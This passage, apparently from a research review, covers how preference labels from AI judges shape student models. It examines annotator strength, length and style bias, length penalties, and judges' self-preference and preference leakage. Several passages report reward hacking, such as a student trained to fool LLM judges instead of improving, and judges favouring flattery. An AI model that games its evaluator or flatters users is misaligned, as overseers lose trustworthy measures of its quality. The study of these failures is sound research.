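The order of these scores means very little. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-125M and human runs with five other random splits of the data, they got averages of 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.35, while the scores in the table span only 0.39. OPT-125M's labels scored above the human labels with all seven student models they tried on dialogue, but when GPT-4 compared the answers on 100 prompts, the two were nearly tied. OPT-125M's labels seem to have been as good as human ones for this purpose.

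It is less fair to say that a tiny model judges as well as GPT-4, because OPT-125M had seen around 50,000 examples of what this dataset's annotators liked and GPT-4 had seen none. An annotator trained this way is effectively a reward model, and when Tao and Li trained OPT-125M as an ordinary reward model, the student scored 4.86, practically the same. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which also weights labels by the annotator's confidence, drops the implicit reward for the same reason and has the small model output a score directly. OPT-125M did not need many labels, however. With a sixteenth of the data, or about 6,000 human labels, it still produced a student nearly as good as one trained on human labels (4.31 to 4.37).

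OPT-125M's labels matched the human ones on only 60.6% of pairs, about as low as PaLM 2 XS's agreement on summaries. Tao and Li explain how such labels can work. They used the separate reward model to measure the difference in quality between the two answers in each pair. Where OPT-125M's label matched the human one, the chosen answer scored 2.27 higher on average than the other. Where the labels differed, OPT-125M's choice scored only 0.36 lower on average, and in 44% of those cases the reward model scored it higher.

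The answer that OPT-125M chose was better by an average of 1.23 across all pairs, compared with 1.52 for the human choice. The small model's choices kept about 80% of the difference in quality, even though they differed from the human choices on almost 40% of the pairs. If the same number of disagreements had been spread randomly across the pairs, the average difference would have shrunk to about 0.32.

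Tao and Li also reversed a random 39.4% of the human labels, and the student's score fell to 3.91. Training only on the reversed labels gave 1.53, worse than no training, whereas training only on the pairs where OPT-125M's labels differed from the human ones gave 4.01. The percentage of correct labels is therefore a poor guide to their value unless one also knows which pairs are mislabelled.

### When the annotator's strength matters

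All these results come from everyday dialogue and summaries, where many pairs contain a plainly worse answer that almost any sensible annotator will spot. In the other pairs, there may be little difference for a stronger annotator to find. Tao and Li asked GPT-4 to judge each pair ten times. On pairs where OPT-125M and people disagreed, GPT-4's more frequent verdict got 66% of the votes on average. Ten tosses of a fair coin would average 62%, so GPT-4 was close to guessing on these pairs.

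A stronger labeller should help when the difference between two answers is large but hard to see, as with a plausible proof that has one false step. The multiple-choice questions in the Tencent study were of this kind, and GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled them no better than chance. Tao and Li's results give no reason to think that OPT-125M would have done better on those questions.

It should also matter more as the student improves. A good student makes fewer gross errors, so two of its answers will more often be close in quality, and the easy pairs that carried the small annotators become rare. Tsai and colleagues have some evidence on this, from experiments they ran in late 2024. They replaced GPT-4o as judge with an open model from the student's own family:

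- Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 31.7% against GPT-4o, kept 62% of its gain when Llama 3.1 70B did the labelling, or roughly 8 points out of 14.
- Mistral 7B, which started at only 6.8%, kept 82% of its gain with Mistral Large 2, or between 9 and 10 points out of 12.

Against an older GPT-4, the Llama student kept 45% of its gain and the Mistral student kept all of it. In both tests the better student lost more with a weaker judge, as one would expect. But these are single runs with two students, and Mistral Large 2 is the larger of the two replacement judges. GPT-4o also did the grading, which may have raised the scores of students trained on its labels. The team also used GPT-4o to generate the example answers for the runs it judged, so replacing it seems to have changed those answers as well as the labels.

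How strongly training optimises against the labels also matters. DPO on a fixed dataset uses each label a few times at most, whereas training with a live judge gives the student many chances to exploit the judge's errors. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this with small Qwen3 judges that they had trained to reproduce the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first, but the two kinds performed similarly on a fixed test set.

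Students trained with judges that scored without reasoning first earned higher and higher scores from their own judge, while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. This happened even with the largest of these judges, which had 14 billion parameters. Training with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters produced a student that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not close the gap.

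The successful student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to fool language-model judges rather than to write better, so its success doesn't show that reasoning counts for more than size. It fooled gpt-oss-120b and the GPT-4.1 judge of a newer version of Arena-Hard as well as the judge it trained with. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, it won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A stronger annotator therefore doesn't prevent this failure if training optimizes hard enough against its judgments, and an evaluation that relies on another model may not reveal it.

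### Judges and real readers

In most of these experiments, "better" means better according to a model. Lee and colleagues used human raters, but people who compare answers for a study differ somewhat from readers who are looking for information.

Zhang and colleagues, who collected the Reddit, Quora and Zhihu answers described earlier, tested judges against such readers. They gave four models the real answers to each question and had them rank the answers by likely popularity. A random pick would find the most popular of four answers 25% of the time. Claude found it 16% of the time, DeepSeek and ChatGPT 14%, and Llama 8%. Tied scores may account for part of the shortfall. Correlations with the true order were somewhat better but still poor, at 0.18 for Claude and between zero and −0.13 for the others. A small predictor that used ratings of each answer's logic, emotional appeal and expression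 reached 0.36, so the text contained usable signs of popularity.

Judges may still know what people want. The same study had 100 people compare real answers with model-written ones and say which they would rather like or endorse. They chose the model's answer 60% of the time, even though they thought the real one looked more human in 93% of cases.

Votes also depend on who wrote an answer, how early it appeared and how many people saw it. Zhang and colleagues compare answers only within a question, which removes some of these influences, and they describe votes as a measure of engagement, not preference. For most assistants, the better target is probably the choice people make when asked to compare two answers. Human preference labels record that choice, so a judge that matches them predicts what people pick in such comparisons. A developer who wants answers that people would seek out or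 share needs different data.

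## Length and style bias

Longer answers win more preference comparisons than shorter ones. Some deserve to win because they include a step or caveat that the shorter answer omits. Others win because the judge favours length beyond what the content warrants, which is length bias. A student model trained on these preferences can also learn to write much longer answers, even when the chosen answers are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. These three effects need to be measured separately.

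### Measuring length bias

The simplest check for length bias is to correlate scores with length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 for a standard reward model, even though the model's training data had no explicit preference for length. This correlation reflects both bias and merit, because scores should rise when the additional text carries information.

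*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias more precisely, as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the chosen answer is longer minus its accuracy on pairs where the chosen answer is shorter. A judge that gets 90% of the first group right and 60% of the second has a length bias of 30 percentage points.

The accuracy measure of length bias treats human labels as correct, but people also favour longer answers. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset of about 31,000 judgements by 227 annotators. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match 57% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena. A judge that copied every human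 label would have zero length bias by the accuracy measure. High agreement with people therefore doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased, because some of the agreement may come from a shared preference for longer answers.

A better test keeps the content fixed and changes only the length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) does this with school maths problems, using a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, padded or not. An older reward model based on DeBERTa preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes chose the short wrong answer instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove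 the bias towards long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

Length bias in the student can be assessed by comparing the length gap in its training pairs with the change in length of its own answers. The gap in the pairs can be as small as in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, where *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that chosen answers were longer by fewer than three words on average. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight length skew. The source of the labels also affects answer length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a student trained on pairs labelled by the size of the answering model.

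### Padding, flattery and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of style (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness) by editing answers. They collected 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question and rewrote its answer to exaggerate only that feature, for instance length. It then rewrote the exaggerated version back into a plain one. They compared the two rewrites so that traces of rewriting would not favour either one.

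Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid raters judged the pairs for four of the features. The vagueness questions concerned research on language processing, so three members of the team judged those pairs. This is a weakness because they knew the purpose of the study. The models tested were four open reward models and three language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

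The reward models chose the padded answer in 60% of pairs, and people chose it in 34%. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. On vague answers, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The reward models chose lists in almost 90% of pairs, but so did people, so a strong preference for lists is not necessarily an error in a judge.

The result on flattery matters most for AI feedback. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The three judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, so labels from such a judge will favour flattering answers much more often than labels from human annotators would.

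People disliked padding in this study but preferred longer answers in MultiPref. The two findings are compatible because longer answers in MultiPref usually differ in content as well, whereas the edited answers here only had more words. Raters also often disagreed about padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement, counting a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, which means that all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six. The verdict on any single pair was therefore close to chance, even though people leaned against padding overall.

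Part of the models' bias probably comes from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54% of the time. This lean is small, but the trained models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did. The reward models also favoured padding, even though the data included *OffsetBias* (2024), a dataset with deliberately long rejected answers.

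To repair the reward models, the team fine-tuned them on counterexamples. For each feature, they took training pairs in which neither answer had it, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained on 500 to 1,000 of the new pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often the models chose the exaggerated answer | Change in how often they contradicted people |
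|---|---|---|
| Length | −15 (−30 to −1) | −3 (−18 to +11) |
| Lists | −10 (−20 to 0) | +5 (−5 to +15) |
| Jargon | −26 (−39 to −13) | −17 (−31 to −3) |
| Flattery | −8 (−23 to +7) | +4 (−11 to +19) |
| Vagueness | −30 (−43 to −17) | −23 (−36 to −9) |

Fine-tuning on counterexamples clearly worked for jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models chose padded answers less often but agreed with people no more than before, perhaps because the human verdicts on those pairs were so noisy. The models had not favoured lists and flattery more than people did, so the counterexamples may have pushed them too far the other way. Fine-tuning on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the preference for padding to 45%, still above the human 34%, and lowered the RewardBench score by about one point. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train student models with the fine-tuned reward models, so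 the effect on students is unknown.

### Instructions and data filters

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the judge to ignore length. The prompt in the study above only asked the three judges for the better response, so the results show their default length bias but not how much such an instruction would reduce it.

More detailed instructions can make length bias worse. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of rubric-based training in which criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90% of the total weight, and longer answers met more of them. A rubric that lists things to include rewards length unless it also penalises content that doesn't belong.

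Developers can also filter pairs by length after labelling, as the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3. Its labels were based on model size, so they favoured length even without a judge, because larger models write longer answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the team capped the length difference between chosen and rejected answers at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn subsets. The cap removes the most extreme pairs, but chosen answers can still be consistently longer, and a dataset in which every chosen answer was 90 tokens longer would pass.

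Pairs of equal length can still contain other shortcuts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined maths answers from two pairs of models, one of which produced answers of nearly equal length. A simple classifier given only formatting, such as bold type, scored 83% and 100% at separating chosen answers from rejected ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A student model can learn that formatting instead of the maths. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tests this possibility directly, using pairs that differ in their number of bold sections.

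Balancing a dataset so that long answers no longer win more often can make the reward model less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues describe one case in which accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Even a perfect correction would lower measured accuracy somewhat, because the human labels in the test also favour length. But another study found real damage. After balancing, the student's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the SFT model, and they lost 45% of their comparisons and won 25%. On questions where people preferred the longer answer, balancing more than doubled the reward model's failure rate.

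### Penalties in the training loss

R-DPO, a variant of DPO, leaves the pairs alone and changes the loss. Write u for the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen answer A and the rejected answer B, and |A| and |B| for their lengths in tokens. The loss becomes

loss = −log σ( u + α(|A| − |B|) ).

The developer sets α. With α at 0.005, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 0.5 inside the sigmoid. Because length already accounts for part of the win, the student learns less from the pair, and the update's weight at the start of training is 0.38 instead of DPO's 0.50. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62 because the answer won despite being shorter.

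Ferrara and colleagues trained students on MultiPref with the R-DPO loss. Ordinary DPO lengthened the answers of a small Qwen model from 289 to 385 tokens, and those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 310 to 378. R-DPO removed 77% of the increase for Qwen and 89% for Llama.

To see whether that was too much, the team used held-out labels to measure how much better the student's implicit reward predicted the annotators' choices on pairs of clearly different length than on other pairs. After DPO, the advantage was 13 points for the small model and 9 or 10 for the larger one, a sign that both had learned the preference for length. After R-DPO, it was −4 points for both, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a new preference for short answers. With SamPO, another published length correction for DPO, both students wrote longer answers than they did with DPO.

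A fixed length penalty lowers the score by the same amount for every token, whether the token is filler or part of a necessary step. *CoLD* (2025), a study of reward models for mathematical reasoning, found that a length penalty alone shortened solutions without making more of them correct, and could lower accuracy, probably because it removed useful reasoning along with the redundant parts.

### Length-controlled win rates

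Correcting for bias at evaluation changes the student's score without changing the student. AlpacaEval did not correct for length at first, because its developers had found similar biases in people. Model builders then learned to raise their scores with longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 23%.

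Their length-controlled win rate comes from a logistic regression fitted to the judge's verdicts. For student m, baseline b and instruction x, the probability that the judge prefers the student's answer is

P = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ).

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second, ΔL is the student's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from added length. The third term adjusts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline, with γₓ estimated from all the models on the leaderboard.

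Dubois and colleagues compute the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities. Suppose the quality term is −0.2, φ is 0.6, the student's answer is one standard deviation longer and the instruction term is zero. The length term is then 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46, and the student wins with probability σ(0.26), or 56%. Without the length term, the probability is σ(−0.2), or 45%.

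The regression holds only length constant. If the student also uses more lists or flatters the user more, any advantage from that stays in the quality term. The correction can also go too far. When a model's longer answers win because they contain more useful content, the regression attributes some of that advantage to length and removes it.

Length control worked well for GPT-4 Turbo, whose win rates under the concise and detailed prompts moved to 42% and 52%. It worked much less well for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, where the gap between the prompts shrank only from 14 points to 12. Part of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful. Length control also accounts for part of AlpacaEval's close agreement with Chatbot Arena; without it, the correlation was 0.94. A student model with a good length-controlled score may still write answers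 that are too long.

### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that all such remedies are vulnerable to what they call reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and formatting tend to occur together, and reward models score responses higher for several of them. If a developer removes this effect for one feature, training can still raise the reward through the others.

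In their main experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, using a reward model near the top of the benchmarks. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four students at each setting. They then tested the students on multiple-choice questions and free-form trivia questions, and asked the students how confident they were in each trivia answer.

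| Penalty per 100 tokens | Mean answer length | Multiple choice | Trivia | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 tokens | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 tokens | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 tokens | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The student models trained with the largest penalty were wrong more often on trivia and slightly more confident. Training without a penalty left error rate and confidence about where they had been before, so the penalty caused the change. A team that checked only length and multiple-choice results would have judged the penalty a success.

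A length penalty probably discourages hedging, because hedging takes words. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower even without a length penalty. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty.

The mechanism doesn't explain the whole result. Stated confidence rose by only four points, while accuracy fell by 15, and trivia answers need so few words that a length penalty should hardly affect them. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the students' reward had come to depend more on confidence. The confidence interval for the 41% is also wide, from 29% to 52%. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden harm, but weaker evidence that the pressure moved to confidence.

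R-DPO produced a similar pattern on MultiPref. At its published strength (α = 0.02), the small model's answers fell sharply to 138 tokens and its use of Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO.

A length correction can also fail because it targets the wrong comparison. One published method estimates the typical score for answers of each length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues tested this method on five reward models. When they pooled answers to all prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, which are what training compares, the correlation got slightly stronger, from 0.10 to 0.12, so the pooled result was misleading. With one of the reward models, the correction reduced accuracy in picking the best of 64 maths answers from 71.5% to 67.9%.

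The team also examined 30 published works on correcting biases, and none had measured enough to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a student or select answers, then checking the results for correctness, confidence and flattery as well as length. This is demanding, but a test on fixed pairs of answers cannot show what a student will do once training has changed its answers.

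### Learning the size of the bias

BA-DPO is partly a response to this problem. Like R-DPO, it adds a term to the DPO loss so that the student doesn't have to account for the annotators' bias, but it learns the size of the term from the labels:

loss = −log σ( u + θ(δ(A) − δ(B)) ).

Here δ is 1 if an answer has an attribute the developer specified, such as being long, and 0 otherwise. The bias parameter θ can be the same for all annotators or differ between them. On MultiPref, the small model's θ settled at about 0.8. Pairs in which a long answer beat a short one then had an initial weight of 0.31, and pairs in which a short answer beat a long one had an initial weight of 0.69. Pairs of similar length kept DPO's initial weight of 0.50.

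The labels can't fully determine θ, because the predicted votes would stay the same if every long answer deserved a little more reward and every annotator were a little less biased. The labels show how annotators differ, but not how much of their shared taste is bias. This limit matters for AI feedback, because when a single judge supplies all the labels, there are no differences between annotators to learn from. By default, BA-DPO keeps the student near the SFT model's rate of the attribute, but a developer can set a different target.

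Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method with biases they had planted. They ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who favoured some names. The SFT models used each group of names about half the time. DPO raised the favoured groups' share to 96–99%, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that increase.

On MultiPref, BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO had added. The students' advantage in predicting labels on pairs of different length fell to 0–2 points for the small model and 3–5 points for the larger one, whereas under R-DPO it had reversed. The annotators favoured Markdown as strongly as length, but DPO barely increased the students' use of it. DPO did leave them with an advantage of about 7 points in predicting labels on pairs that differed in formatting. BA-DPO removed this advantage in the small model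 and halved it in the larger one.

These results make BA-DPO the more careful correction, but they don't show that it prevents substitution. BA-DPO corrects only for declared attributes. When Ferrara and colleagues declared just one of the two planted biases, the other stayed in the student, and the method removed only part of the declared one. They also report no loss of quality, but for length they measured quality with a reward model whose scores for the larger students rose with answer length. They did not measure factual accuracy or stated confidence, where the length penalty caused harm in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

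## Self-preference and favour towards related models

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, above what their quality warrants. Unlike length bias, it depends on which model wrote the answer. A model that judges well often writes well too, so some of its preferences for its own answers are correct, and a measure of self-preference has to exclude those.

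The share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its own answer can overstate or understate its bias, as Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight current models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors', but the eight judges together also ranked Claude first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, but it still ranked its answers higher than the other judges did.

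The team therefore compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average is slightly inflated because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes other answers down, so a true promotion of about 1.07 places would produce a gap of 1.22.

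A judge's self-preference can appear in its rankings even when its raw scores don't show it. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.2 places higher, presumably because it graded strictly in general but was less strict with its own answers.

### Subtracting a reference verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measure self-preference against a reference judge. They write δ for the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and a competitor's, and b for the judge's bias towards its own answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the judge picks itself with probability σ(δ + b), while an unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average difference over all prompts:

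DBG = average of [ σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) ].

Suppose δ is 0.5 and b is 0.4. The judge then picks its own answer 71% of the time, and an unbiased judge would pick it 62% of the time, so the DBG score is 9 points. The other 12 points above 50% are due to the answer's higher quality.

In one of the team's tests, Qwen2.5 72B slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, giving them 52.3% of the wins when the reference verdict was 54.5%. Llama judged the same answers to be even, so comparing only the two models' verdicts would suggest mild self-preference by Qwen.

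Since nobody has an unbiased judge, the team used the majority verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The subtraction also removes any part of the bias that this panel shares. In the example above, a panel with a bias of 0.2 towards the same answers would pick them 67% of the time, and the DBG score would fall from 9 points to 4. A panel with the full bias of 0.4 would reduce the score to zero.

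Chen and colleagues compared the panel's judgements with people's on 100 pairs. They agreed on 74, and their overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%. This suggests that the panel is generally competent, but the comparison couldn't reveal a preference for one model family over another because both answers in every pair came from Llama models.

The DBG score can also be high because a judge is incompetent rather than because it prefers its own text. When Qwen2.5 models of different sizes compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had a DBG score of 41.7% and the 14-billion-parameter model had one of 2.1%. A judge that chose at random would give itself half the wins, so if its answers deserved almost none, its DBG score would be close to 50% without any self-preference. This may explain much of the finding that small models are more biased. *Self-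 and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in telling good answers from bad.

### Differences between judges

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had models judge one another's answers on Arena-Hard and converted the verdicts to Elo ratings. They compared each judge's rating of itself with the average rating it received from the others. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the other judges did, and GLM-4 Flash rated itself 90% higher. On the team's own set of prompts, the differences ranged from −21% to +56%. The direction of these differences is more informative than their size, because the percentages depend on the Elo scale's arbitrary starting point.

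*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) controls for answer quality by comparing only answers that are about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models on a ten-point scale, and the team kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against the matched answers, seeing each pair in both orders. Self-preference is measured as the share of these pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus the share of pairs written by two other models in which it chose a preselected answer both times.

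For LongCat-Flash-Chat, these shares were 74.1% and 43.4%, giving it the highest bias in the study, +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, because it chose itself in only 19.3% of pairs. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly marked themselves down and three did neither. Models that wrote better responses were not reliably fairer judges.

The subtraction mainly corrects for indecision, although the team says it removes a judge's general preferences in style. When two other models wrote the answers, the preselected one should win about half of the consistent verdicts, whatever style the judge prefers. A judge that always picks the longer of two equally good answers, and writes the longest answers itself, would get the maximum score of +0.5 without regard to authorship.

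To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had four of the self-favouring judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This lowered the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three judges' bias fell by less than a fifth on average. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

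A judge's bias also varies by task. GPT-4o underrated itself on Arena-Hard, but in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), it favoured its own image captions, and the other eleven models in the study also favoured theirs. To find out whether a judge favours itself, a developer therefore has to test it on the kind of answers it will label.

### Recognition and authorship labels

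One proposed cause is that judges recognise their own writing. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. This is only a correlation, and a distinctive style could produce both effects. Ansari and colleagues tested this by showing the judges which model had written each answer. If recognition caused the bias, the names should have strengthened it, but the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions.

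Chae and colleagues got a different result when they told judges which answers were the judges' own. To keep writing style out of the experiment, they had ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale. When the judges weren't told which selections were their own, seven of the ten still scored their own higher on average, but this self-preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. For example, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly.

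The team then labelled selections of similar quality as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", with half of the labels false. On average, judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, regardless of its actual source. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the first label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the second.

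Labelling research proposals as the judge's own also raised their overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, although it lowered their feasibility scores. The two studies of labels may be compatible, since a judge can recognise an answer as its own from a model's name only if it can identify itself as that model. For preference labelling, the finding matters most when a model revises and grades its own drafts, because the prompt may identify who wrote them. Ordinary labelling prompts don't name the author, and this effect cannot explain the self-preference that Ansari and colleagues measured without names.

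### Probability, style and shared training data

Another explanation is that judges favour text to which they assign high probability. A model's own answers consist of tokens to which it gave high probability, and related models will often give the same text high probability. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Who Judges Matters* with judges from four open families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No judge was given its own answers, only those of another model from its family and of models from the other three.

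Answer quality can also distort this comparison. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% of the available votes, while the other judges gave them 54.4%, so it favoured its own family by about 8 points. Comparing the 62% with the 46% it gave other families' answers on average would suggest a bias of 16 points. Measured against the other judges' votes, all four judges favoured their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. The effect is not universal. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge marked its own down by 2.8.

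Awuni and colleagues also recorded the probability each judge assigned to the beginning of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for the others, so a typical token was about twice as probable in answers from the judge's family. Once their statistical model included this difference, the estimated effect of family on the log-odds of a vote fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't prove it, since probable text may also be clearer or more correct. A direct test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

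The results of Chae and colleagues don't count strongly against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference, although the team reads them that way. Their judges scored selections of sentences that none of the models had written, so the wording of a judge's own selections was no more familiar to it than the wording of the others.

Style is closely connected with probability. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same lively style. The DBG score of the base model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and that of the chat model Qwen2.5 7B fell from 8.4% to 5.9% after a humorous rewrite. Removing the answering models' own styles therefore removes part of the bias, but it also makes the wording less typical of those models, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for a style from a preference for probable text.

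Training different models on the same data can reduce their preference for their own answers. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations, and the resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1% and 1.1% against each other. The developers' own chat versions, trained on different data, scored 6.1% and 7.6%. Presumably the two fine-tuned models wrote more similar answers, which reduced each judge's preference for its own.

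Shared data can also lead a model to favour related models. In the study by Koyama and colleagues, the captioning model LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which reuse parts of its training pipeline. But related models usually share an architecture and a developer as well as data, so this result doesn't show which of these causes the favour.

### Preference leakage

A student model can learn to write like a judge from an unrelated family. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave that name to judges' bias towards students trained on data from the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts and fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the resulting students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

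The preference leakage score compares two judges and their two students. For each student, it takes the win rate given by the related judge, subtracts the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, and divides by that average. The score is the mean of the two results. Suppose each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%. The average for each student is 50%, so the score is 12 / 50, or 24%. The team found almost exactly this score for GPT-4o and Gemini.

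The team also tested more distant relationships, always with Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Test | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did both jobs | 23.6% |
| Writer descends from the judge | A student of the judge wrote answers for a new student | 19.3% with the same prompts, 22.3% with new ones |
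| Same family, similar generation | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged | 2.8% |

The second row is perhaps the most worrying, because the favour hardly weakened after passing through an intermediate model. A developer who trains on an open dataset may not know which model's answers are two steps back. The low score in the last row could be due to GPT-3.5 Turbo's weakness as a judge rather than to distance, which would be less reassuring, since a judge that chooses at random shows no leakage.

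The score also cannot show which of the two judges is biased. If GPT-4o had been neutral and Gemini had given its own student 74% of the wins, the score would still have been about 25%. Every comparison with a high score involved Gemini, while the one between GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1%. Those two judges may have hardly favoured their own students, or they may have both preferred the same student.

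When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their students' answers, the judges did no better than chance. A small classifier trained for the task picked the right student out of three 82% of the time. The students' writing therefore had distinctive features, which could influence a judge even if the judge didn't explicitly recognise the student. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths.

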